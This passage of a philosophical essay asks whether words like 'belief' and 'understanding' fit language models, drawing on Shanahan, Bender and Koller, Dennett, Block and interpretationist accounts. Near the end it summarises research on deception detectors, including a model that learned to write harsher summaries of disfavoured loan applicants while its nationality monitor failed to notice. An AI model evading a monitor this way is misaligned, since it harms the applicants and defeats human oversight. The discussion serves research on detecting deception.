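This equivalence is too easy to establish, because someone can imagine a body of text with matching statistics for any program that prints text. A pocket calculator matches a very long list of correct sums, but nobody explains calculators that way. The description also fits poorly when developers train a model using automatic checks of its mathematics. The imagined text would have to include correct solutions that no person has written, and asking which words are likely would get much the same answer as asking for the solution.

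### Bob and BOT

Shanahan's main comparison is between two short conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says "I think it's Burundi". Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple chatbot that runs on a hidden preface, and gets the same answer. She might reasonably say that both of them knew the answer.

When Bob answers Alice, he understands that a person is asking, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect what she believes. He has known her for years, so he also has an idea of what she already knows. He means to tell her something, which philosophers and linguists call a communicative intent. If either of them doubts the answer, they can look it up, ask somebody or argue it out, so his answer can be right or wrong about something outside his head.

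Shanahan then considers the bare model and the chat system separately. The bare model sometimes outputs a sequence that has the form of a claim, but that form is special only to the people who read it or wrote the training data. Shanahan grants, for the sake of argument, that the model knows which words tend to follow which, but says this differs from knowing where Burundi is. For example, a model can "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

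Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he concludes that BOT has none. Saying that someone knows something creates expectations about what they will do. If Bob knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Alice can expect him to check a map when she challenges him, and to take his answer back if the map shows he is wrong. Shanahan holds that a system can't have beliefs about the shared world, in the full sense, unless it can revise them in light of evidence from that world, which BOT can't do. He accepts that a model stores or encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech.

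Shanahan goes too far in saying that no internal mechanism of a model can in itself be sensitive to the truth of the sequences the model predicts. If training has produced a procedure for multiplying, the model will give the right product for numbers that never appeared together in its training text, and it will do so because that is the product, which is sensitivity to truth in a fairly plain sense. Shanahan's claim is more convincing for geography. If every text in the training data had put Burundi north of Rwanda, the model would too, and it could not check this against the actual places.

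Shanahan is less definite about reasoning. A valid inference is valid whatever it is about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody needs to have met a squirgle to see it. So a lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that a model reasons. What worries him is reliability. A theorem prover is trustworthy because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of the logic, whereas a model on its own produces arguments by mimicking well-formed ones, and these are often but not always valid. He accepts that researchers might one day look inside a model and find a mechanism that does follow the logic. (The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has a related complaint about calling reasoning traces "thinking".)

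### A claim about words

Many readers took the 2022 paper to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In his 2024 note, Shanahan rejects that reading and regrets some of the sentences that led to it. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, he prefers to ask how people use a word rather than what a thing ultimately is. When he writes that language models "do not literally have beliefs", he means that "belief" is not always the right word for what lies behind a model's output, even when it would be right if a person had said the same thing.

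The word's original home, he says, is the activity of people and other animals that find things out and then behave differently. Someone asks whether the pot over there is full of water. A person can walk across, look in and report back, and a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan arranges systems in order of how close they come to this. The bare function is at the bottom because it does nothing by itself, and the simple chatbot is one step up. Above that are systems that accept images, then systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a character in a simulated world. The higher the system, the less caution the word "belief" needs. (He has also suggested that mental words are fairly safe for anyone who describes a model's output as role play.)

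This makes his conclusion much narrower than the slogan people took from it. Suppose the travel chatbot recommends the train, then searches the operator's website, finds that the train is cancelled and recommends the coach. The search is roughly a textual version of looking in the pot. By Shanahan's own standard, "it thought the train was running" needs fewer caveats for this chatbot than for BOT. Many products now have this kind of search.

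He resists this a little in his 2022 paper. When Alice looks something up, he says, the change in her reflects her nature as a language-using animal in a community of others, and is more than an update to a model of word sequences. That is surely a difference between Alice and a chatbot, but he doesn't establish that belief depends on it. He has similar reservations about images and robots. A system that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the kennel rather than the dog, and SayCan, a robot that used a language model to suggest household actions such as finding a sponge, had a tiny range of language compared with any person. Both examples are reasons to look at how a particular system works, as he recommends.

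### Does the training exclude understanding?

Shanahan takes the point about communicative intent from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. The relation contains each pair $(e, i)$ in which someone can use expression $e$ to convey intent $i$. For "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. To understand is to recover $i$ from $e$. A training text contains only the expressions, so a model that learns from text alone sees one half of every pair, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot work out the other half. They compare this to learning the programming language Java from source code alone, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs output.

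They illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works well for small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar exchanges, and A makes sense of the reply because she assumes that someone meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus doesn't know what a stick or a bear is and can't send anything useful.

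*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if meaning consists of links to intents, a system that deals only with forms fails to understand by definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a language model has no intent of its own and that the human operator usually supplies one, but objects to including intent in the definition of meaning.

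The story also contains a prediction that doesn't rely on the definition. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, restates it as the claim that harder questions would inevitably expose the octopus's shallow understanding. In 2019 the prediction looked good. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, the plea about the bear and the sticks, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now answer such questions with relevant advice. This makes the bear question a poor test, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the web is full of advice about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

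Their argument also applies less widely than it once did, because by "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings. Developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings, and can train them on whether the code they write runs correctly, which supplies some of what was missing in the Java example.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the same idea in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They say that nothing a model writes rests on an intent to communicate, a picture of the world or an idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training never involved exchanging thoughts with anyone. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this an exclusion argument, because it uses a model's history to rule out the mental explanation from the start. (Two of the four philosophers who wrote the paper work at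 Google, which sells such models.) They also discuss superfluity arguments, in which prediction already explains the output and so mental states add nothing, and robustness arguments, in which a model's failures on slightly altered tasks are taken to show that it lacks an ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the factual premise of exclusion arguments may be false. A model might learn to represent what readers want in the course of predicting text, which is especially plausible when training rewards it for answers that people prefer. They also argue that nobody knows enough about minds to be sure what a mind requires. Some deflationists say, for instance, that pain requires a body, but cognitive scientists still disagree about that.

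The first reply establishes only a possibility, and anyone who claims that a given chatbot models its reader needs evidence too. But the exclusion argument relies on the broad principle that training on sequences alone cannot produce a model of what the sequences are about, and Othello-GPT is a small-scale counterexample. It was trained only on lists of moves and developed activations that track the board. This refutes the principle, but an Othello board is far simpler than a reader's state of mind, so the example doesn't show what chatbots represent.

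Even if language models lack communicative intent, most mental words could still apply to them. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without meaning to tell anybody. "The chatbot told me" may imply an intent to communicate, but objecting to "it believes" or "it decided" requires a separate argument. Grzankowski and colleagues accept some of these words more readily than others. They think there are plausible accounts of belief and desire that require little of a system, but they list rational deliberation, along with consciousness, among the states that may require much more. On that view, "considered" will be harder to justify than "believed".

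### Failures on small changes

Grzankowski and colleagues introduce robustness arguments with the example of a tutor whose student does well in arithmetic tests, but no better than chance when other teachers set the questions. The tutor will suspect cheating, or realise that the student had seen the earlier questions before. In these arguments, the same reasoning applies to language models. If a model had a certain ability, it would succeed on every task for which that ability is enough. It fails on some of them, so the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

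Bender and Koller review the best cases, which come from research on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away, its score fell to chance. Another test asked whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers suspected that BERT relied on how many words the sentences shared. They wrote examples in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT scored well below chance. Both studies showed that BERT's score depended on a specific shortcut. This is good evidence that BERT did not reason its way through those tests, but weak evidence about other tasks or later models.

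A single odd failure is much weaker evidence, because a system can have an ability and still fail to show it on a given occasion. Linguists call this the difference between competence and performance. Models used to be notorious, for example, for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the letters one by one. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking.

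Defenders of mental words could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance. The explanation of the strawberry error is legitimate because someone can test it. It implies that models should do better when spaces separate the letters, and should make similar errors in other spelling tasks but not in, say, geography.

The surgeon riddle is a harder case. In the usual version, a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. People then altered the riddle so that the mother dies in the crash or the surgeon is explicitly a man. Models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Some users took this as proof that the models only regurgitate text.

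Grzankowski and colleagues compare the surgeon error to a well-known human one. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. The familiar question triggers a familiar answer before they check the details. Nobody concludes from this that they can't read. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less prone to the surgeon error than models are, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a system can give an absurd answer even when it has the relevant ability. A better test would have the model state who died before answering. If that removed the error, the model could evidently use the information, and the usual riddle had only kept it from doing so. The reports that Grzankowski and colleagues cite date from 2024 and 2025, and are not evidence about models released since.

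Robustness arguments also depend on two judgments that researchers can't settle with test results. The first is how different a new question must be before success on it counts as more than memory, given that people also do better on familiar material. The second is how closely a model's errors should resemble human ones. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A model without that discomfort has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of what belief is, but defining belief as whatever guides a choice would mean that even a chess computer has beliefs.

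### If prediction explains the output

According to a superfluity argument, "it believes the train is faster" would explain a chatbot's answer, but the explanation is unnecessary because the system computed a probability distribution and sampled from it, which accounts for every word. Grzankowski and colleagues say that such an argument works only if the mechanical explanation is better than the mental one and competes with it, so that accepting the mechanical explanation means giving up the mental one.

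Neuroscience makes the first condition hard to meet. When the friend in the travel example says "I'd take the train", nerve cells in her brain cause every movement of her mouth, but a complete account of those cells would not normally lead anyone to conclude that she has no opinion about trains. A few philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland in 1981, have argued that science may show that beliefs don't exist. Others worry that if the physical causes are sufficient, beliefs don't cause anything. But most people think that an explanation in terms of nerve cells and one in terms of beliefs can both be true of the same event, at different levels of detail. A deflationist who uses the superfluity argument must either accept that it also rules out human beliefs or explain why it applies only to machines.

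Arguing from training instead of mechanism has the same problem. A model could learn to complete a logical argument by memorizing the wording or by doing the logic, just as it could learn to complete "37 × 24 = 888" by memorizing the answer or by multiplying. Prediction training is compatible with both, so we can't tell from the training alone which one the model learned.

That also affects the second condition. The mechanical explanation is simpler because it assumes no mental states, but "it predicts the next token" would explain any output. Take the Sally-Anne task, a standard test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model answers "in the basket", the hypothesis that it keeps track of what characters believe implies that it will also get very different stories right, while the hypothesis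 that it matches familiar wording implies that it will fail when the details change. Next-token prediction is compatible with both. The real alternative to the mental explanation is therefore the hypothesis about matching wording, which researchers can test.

We can use detailed mechanical explanations to predict what a model will do, sometimes better than we could with any explanation in mental terms. For example, the explanation about tokens helps us predict how models handle spelling. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that mechanical explanations only account for things afterwards, though that is true of the slogans about next-token prediction and matrix multiplication.

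### What imitation does to the evidence

The deflationist's best answer to the comparison with neuroscience is that people have reasons to explain one another psychologically besides what they say. Each person knows from their own case what it is like to weigh up a journey, and other people have the same kind of brain and body and a common evolutionary history. A friend who says she'd take the train also turns up at the station. These reasons don't apply to a language model, and its training directly rewarded it for producing the kind of text that people with minds write. Its text would therefore show the same outward signs of thought whether or not it had any mental states.

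Probability makes this more exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a speaker weighed up two options, and let $E$ be the statement "I weighed up both options". Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the statement supports the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the friend says this 50 per cent of the time when she has weighed up the options and 5 per cent of the time when she hasn't. The fraction is then 10, and if the probability that she weighed them up was 50 per cent beforehand, it rises to 91 per cent. A chatbot whose fine-tuning included thousands of replies containing that sentence might write it in 90 per cent of cases if something in it compares the options and in 85 per cent if nothing does. The fraction is then 1.06, and the probability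 rises from 50 to 51 per cent.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept an argument of this kind for reports of experience. When a model writes that it is in pain or enjoying itself, they think its training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains the text completely, and in a way that competes with the claim that the model has the experience. The deflationist can say the same about "let me consider both options", since such phrases are also common in human writing.

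The argument is harder to extend to everything a model does. Training on text that contains the phrase is enough to explain why a model writes it, but training on text that contains sums does not by itself explain how a model gets a new sum right, because something in the model has to produce the correct digits. Likewise, if a chatbot switches from recommending the train to recommending the coach when someone raises the train fare in the question, and does so only when the fare is high enough to matter, something in the system is responding to the fare. It may be a rule of thumb too crude to call "considering", but the switch is evidence about how the system reached its recommendation, which the sentence "I weighed up both options" hardly is.

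## The view that behaviour is enough to justify the words

Suppose the travel chatbot recommends the coach when the train is expensive, goes back to the train when the user has to arrive by noon, and asks about luggage when the coach company charges for bags. Someone who treats the chatbot as a person who wants to find the user a good journey and believes the fares and times in the text will correctly predict most of this behaviour. Some philosophers think this success is enough to justify saying that the chatbot wants and believes these things, without first examining how it works inside.

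### Three ways to predict one system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, and called them stances.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. For the chatbot, this would mean following the voltages in a great many chips. In principle the observer could predict everything this way, including what happens if the cooling fails, but nobody could do the calculation.

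From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system works as its designers intended. Descriptions in terms of tokens, attention and softmax mostly belong to this stance. The observer can use them to predict, for example, that replies will vary less at a lower temperature.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. The chatbot ought to believe that the train takes two hours, because the user has said so, and it ought to want to find the user a suitable journey, because a company built it to do that. The observer therefore predicts that it will recommend the train to a user in a hurry.

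Dennett's intentional stance saves a lot of work but fails when the system doesn't behave rationally. Someone who wants to know why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" has to use the design stance and look at the tokenizer. The same is true of people. A doctor who wants to know why a patient is slurring his words may learn more by checking his blood sugar than by considering his beliefs.

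In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett asks whether beliefs are then only a convenient fiction. He thinks they are as real as any other pattern, and he borrows his test for a pattern from the mathematics of data compression. A set of data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than a complete list, even after adding the exceptions:

$$\text{length of description} + \text{length of exceptions} < \text{length of full list}$$

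Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep re-forming one square further along a diagonal. An observer who recognises a glider can predict where it will be in a hundred steps without computing any cells, though the prediction may be wrong if the glider hits something. Gliders aren't part of the game's rules, but an observer who ignored them would miss something that is really on the grid. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this sort in behaviour.

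Anyone who has a language model's weights can predict its output better by running a copy on the same text, which gives the exact next-token distribution, than by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But a single run doesn't show whether the model would still recommend the train if the user had asked in French or given the times in minutes. Someone who assumes that the model believes the train is faster and wants to save the user time can predict the same recommendation in all these cases. Dennett makes a similar point about imaginary Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and still not see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

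John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended mental words for machines in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand what the machine has done or will do, or how to repair it. He thought mental words might be the only reasonably brief way to state what people know about a complicated program, since people rarely know its complete state.

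### Belief as what explains the behaviour

Philosophers call the general position interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. An interpretationist can take the title's question literally, as a question about which desires would best explain what ChatGPT does.

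Lederman and Mahowald reach this position through a puzzle about names. They first defend the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, and that its text inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training data. This idea can account even for sentences nobody has written before, but it has trouble with new names for new things. Suppose a chatbot finds a fault in a user's program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and goes on using the name. No earlier writer used those words for that fault, so the chatbot can't have inherited the reference. If the chatbot has beliefs and intentions, the name refers to the fault because the chatbot meant it to. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can say this without claiming that the chatbot is conscious or even intelligent.

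This kind of argument works only if the behaviour follows a pattern stable enough to explain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether language models have sufficiently robust dispositions to act, and found the evidence inconclusive.

### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest current version of this view in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue from only two premises that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings.

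The first premise is a set of everyday observations. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. If they point out that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it admits the mistake and corrects its answer. The second premise is that mental features are linked, so that having one implies having others. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, intentions involve goals, and anything that selects answers to reach its goals can reason. So anyone who accepts both premises must also accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and can reason.

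Cappelen and Dever describe these links as reasonable inferences with possible exceptions, and the chance of meeting an exception grows with each step. Getting from "it answers" to "it reasons" takes four steps, through action, intention and goals. If each step held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 66 per cent of the time. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the steps are not independent, since they think each part of the network strengthens the case for the rest.

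The word "answers" is a bigger problem. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for a wide variety of sums, yet few people think it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the calculator doesn't answer questions in the relevant sense, because it doesn't understand them. But then the first premise would already assume most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

Cappelen and Dever defend that premise by comparing it with how biologists study frogs. A biologist can find some frogs and examine them without starting from a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, people can tell whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, although linguists still disagree about what a language is. Cappelen and Dever also think people recognise minds with well over 99 per cent accuracy. Hardly anyone mistakes a fridge for a thinker or a neighbour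 for a machine. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) supports part of their argument, as it also says that traditional theories of language and mind have assumptions about human beings built into them.

But an accuracy of 99 per cent on neighbours and fridges is little evidence of accuracy on chatbots. A shop assistant who accepts every genuine banknote and rejects every piece of blank paper might still accept most forgeries. Chatbots are a similarly hard case because they have learned to imitate human writing. Cappelen and Dever do consider ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a short script and briefly fooled a few people. They argue that longer conversations with today's models would have exposed a similar illusion by now. That argument is reasonable for a program with a handful of tricks, but less convincing for a model trained to get better at imitation.

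Cappelen and Dever also argue that people mean these descriptions literally. Someone who says "My fridge is angry with me" will take it back if asked whether fridges can get angry. Someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will, if asked whether it really tells her things, say yes and describe the instructions. Cappelen and Dever made up these exchanges, which are plausible but show at most that people are sincere. The exchanges also use "told" and "found the error", which people might defend just as firmly for a satnav or a spellchecker, so "believes" and "wants" would be a harder test.

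### "It is just autocomplete"

Cappelen and Dever argue that sceptics who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" have given one true description of it but no reason to rule out others. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

A more careful sceptic adds that prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that the system understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

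The argument for this second half of the dilemma is too hasty. Both sides can agree that the chatbot printed "Paris" after a question about France, and that it prints suitable text after thousands of other questions, without deciding whether any of this is understanding. The sceptic can try to explain those facts without using the word "understanding". This returns to the question of whether mental words are superfluous, which depends on whether a description without them can predict what the system will print next.

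### Ascription by default

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest version of this view. They think ordinary people's readiness to say that chatbots know and want things is evidence that they do, though good counterevidence can defeat it. They use an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone writes to a pen pal for a lifetime without meeting them. Nobody would wait to see the pen pal before concluding that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion only because the letters turned out to come from a machine.

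They admit that everyone who ascribes minds to chatbots could be mistaken, but they argue that science should not depart from ordinary usage without a reason. In their example, biologists corrected ordinary usage when they decided that kelp is not a plant, but they would have been wrong to choose a definition so narrow that it excluded most of what people call plants. Similarly, if people readily apply "belief" to chatbots, a theory of belief should at least look for something that chatbots and people have in common.

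Grzankowski and colleagues limit this to states that some plausible theory defines in undemanding terms. In Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role. A chatbot with such a state would have what they call an F-belief, even if human belief involves more. They regard F-beliefs as a real mental kind, so calling one a belief is more than a play on words.

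Their default is therefore partly a claim about the machine's internal states. Ordinary usage justifies saying "believes" for now, but on Fodor's account a researcher who found no suitable internal state would have a reason to withdraw the word. They consider their view compatible with interpretationism but do not commit to it. An interpretationist would not have to withdraw the word as long as the behaviour stayed the same.

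### Thermostats and phones

An obvious objection is that the standard is too low. McCarthy accepted that a thermostat has a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, though he knew that nobody needs them to understand a thermostat. He compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers zero and one, which would hardly be worth having if they were the only numbers, but leaving them out would make the rest of arithmetic more awkward. Lederman and Mahowald likewise accept that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs.

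A stricter reply is that a mental word is justified only if it adds something to a non-mental description. If a phone shows the wrong position on a map, its owner may say that it thinks they're in the car park, which is a good short explanation of the wrong directions it gives. But "its stored location is the car park" is just as short and predicts exactly the same directions. "Thinks" would add something only if the phone did more with the information, for example if it used a payment the owner had just made in a restaurant to work out that the location must be wrong. By this standard, the word isn't justified for the phone or the thermostat.

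Dennett adds that the state of a very simple device is hardly about anything in particular. The same thermostat, with its internal workings unchanged, could regulate the water level in a tank instead of temperature. As a system gets more sources of information and more ways to act on them, fewer interpretations of its states fit. That makes belief a matter of degree, which some people will find hard to accept, but it still places thermostats far below people on the scale.

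### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the classic argument that behaving intelligently is not enough to make something intelligent. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would behave like an intelligent person for the hour. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, since the people who chose which conversations to include did all the thinking.

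Nobody could build this machine, because there are far more possible sensible hour-long conversations than atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the claim that having a mind is nothing more than behaving in a certain way.

Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem because they treat behaviour as evidence and don't make that claim. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. To weaken the case that language models have minds, a critic has to identify a feature that Block's machine lacks, explain why minds need it and show that language models lack it too.

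Interpretationists have a harder choice, since they say that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. They can insist that the beliefs of the people who compiled the table explain the machine's behaviour better. But an observer who didn't know about the table could not tell, so this reply lets facts about the machine's insides count. Their other option is to accept that the machine thinks. Michael Pelczar leans this way in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, where he argues that an input-output architecture comparable to that of a human brain is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

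A language model is not Block's lookup table, because it has far too few weights to store all the conversations it could have, so it has to compute its replies. This answers the suggestion that chatbots merely look things up, but only by appealing to how they work.

### More than one story that fits

Wilder, a machine-learning researcher who thinks it reasonable to describe language models as having beliefs, accepts that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. If a chatbot recommends the train, it may want the user to arrive early and believe that the train is faster, or it may want the user to be late and believe that the train is slower. Wilder therefore thinks that predictability is not enough, and that an observer also needs a standard for what a rational agent in that position ought to believe.

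Decision theory makes the difficulty exact. It describes a rational agent as choosing the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to each possible situation $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is how much it values the result of doing $a$ in that situation. If an observer replaces $p(s)$ with some other probability $q(s)$ and multiplies each utility by $p(s)/q(s)$, every sum stays the same. Here are two invented chatbots that differ in how likely they think the train is to be on time.

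| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the train is on time | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of the train if it is on time / late | 10 / 5 | 16 / 2 |
| Value of the coach if the train is on time / late | 8 / 8 | 12.8 / 3.2 |
| Expected utility of the train | 9 | 9 |
| Expected utility of the coach | 8 | 8 |

Both recommend the train, and would go on agreeing however the options changed, so long as the observer rescaled the values in the same way. But B has very odd values, which make an identical coach journey count four times as much on days when the train is on time. Wilder cites Leonard Savage's theorem, which shows that an agent's choices fix its probabilities if they meet certain conditions of consistency. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the situation in this way. So the observer can rule B out, but only by assuming something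 about which values are sensible.

More evidence can also rule out some interpretations. An observer who suspects that the chatbot wants the user to be late can change the journey times and see what it recommends. Some competing interpretations will survive this test, such as that the chatbot wants to help and that it wants the user's approval, because the two usually lead to the same replies. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. This is easier to accept for a travel recommendation than for the question of whether a system is lying.

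### When the prompt changes the belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem in practice in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A method for detecting deception needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants. They argue that these states are hard to establish in current language models and may even be underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles them.

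One reason is that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes. Suppose a chatbot normally says that the train takes two hours, but says four when a hidden instruction mentions engineering works. The second reply could be a lie, or, just as naturally, the instruction could have changed the chatbot's belief, making both replies honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that some experiments that look like tests of lying may involve honest answers.

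This is not yet an objection to interpretationism, because people also change their minds when they hear about engineering works. Instructions that contain no evidence are a problem for it. If a prompt tells the model to play a railway enthusiast who exaggerates, and the model then says that the train takes an hour, it may believe this, be lying or be playing a part. With a person, an observer could wait until the performance was over and see which train she caught, but an instance of the model often has no behaviour outside the one text.

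Interpretationists can ascribe beliefs to each instance of a chatbot separately, so that different prompts produce different believers. Wilder asks whether this is right, or whether there is one underlying agent whose inconsistent answers are evidence against its having beliefs. Treating instances as separate believers removes the contradiction. But if each set of beliefs lasts for only one conversation, learning what the chatbot believes today does not help anyone predict what it will say tomorrow, and prediction was the reason for using the word "belief".

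### Forecasting new behaviour

Interpretationism has a consequence that researchers can test. Mental words are justified to the degree that they forecast new behaviour better than a description without them. One way to measure this is to have both descriptions assign a probability to each new reply $y_i$ before seeing it, and to compute the average gain:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P_{\text{mental}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{plain}}(y_i)}$$

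Suppose the chatbot answers ten new questions and recommends the train seven times. An observer who gives the train a probability of 0.7 every time predicts the replies fairly well. A second observer assumes that the chatbot believes the stated fares and wants to save money, and so gives the cheaper option a probability of 0.9. If the chatbot recommends the cheaper option nine times out of ten, the second observer's predictions are better by 0.41 bits per reply on average.

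But that plain description was weak. A better one, "It recommends the option with the smaller number after the pound sign", would do as well as the mental description on all ten questions, so the gain would be zero. To test which description is better, a researcher needs questions on which they disagree, such as one in which the user mentions that the printed coach fare is out of date and has since doubled. A chatbot that takes the correction into account is behaving as if it believed the new fare. Mental descriptions also have a practical use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the mental states that people attribute to one another as levers for intervention, and someone who knows which false belief led to a recommendation knows what to correct.

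Smith and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for deception. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, or because it wants its owner to think it needs to go out. How it behaves when the owner is obviously sceptical might show which. In their example from machine learning, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not catch this.

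The model may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but think it would take further work to find out. Both descriptions fit everything the model did in training, but they lead to different predictions for a prompt that makes it clear nobody is monitoring the summaries. A model that was hiding something would no longer have a reason to, while a habit would probably continue. The same model could pass a test for "believes the applicant earns £30,000" and fail one for "wants to deceive the monitor", because each phrase is tested separately by whether using it improves forecasts of the model's behaviour.

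## The view that the right internal states are needed

Suppose two chatbots give the same answers to ten questions about a train journey, such as when the user will arrive and whether she can make a noon meeting. The first stores the journey time as two hours and works out every answer from it. The second prints ten replies that somebody wrote in advance. An observer who sees only the answers can't tell the chatbots apart. But if an engineer changes the stored time to three hours, the first chatbot's answers change to match. The second has no stored time, so the engineer would have to rewrite its replies one by one.

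Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that stands for what it believes, and uses that state as a belief. By this standard, neither the scripted chatbot nor Block's machine with its table of conversations would believe that the train takes two hours. The scripted chatbot would probably answer an eleventh question badly, so in practice representationalists and interpretationists often agree. But an interpretationist would stop saying that the chatbot believes this because of the bad answer itself, while a representationalist would take the bad answer as a sign that the internal state is missing.

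Herrmann and Levinstein also have a practical reason for looking inside. Researchers can find out how confident people are by paying them for good forecasts. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, someone who gives a claim the probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If her actual confidence is $p$, her expected payment is

$$E = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

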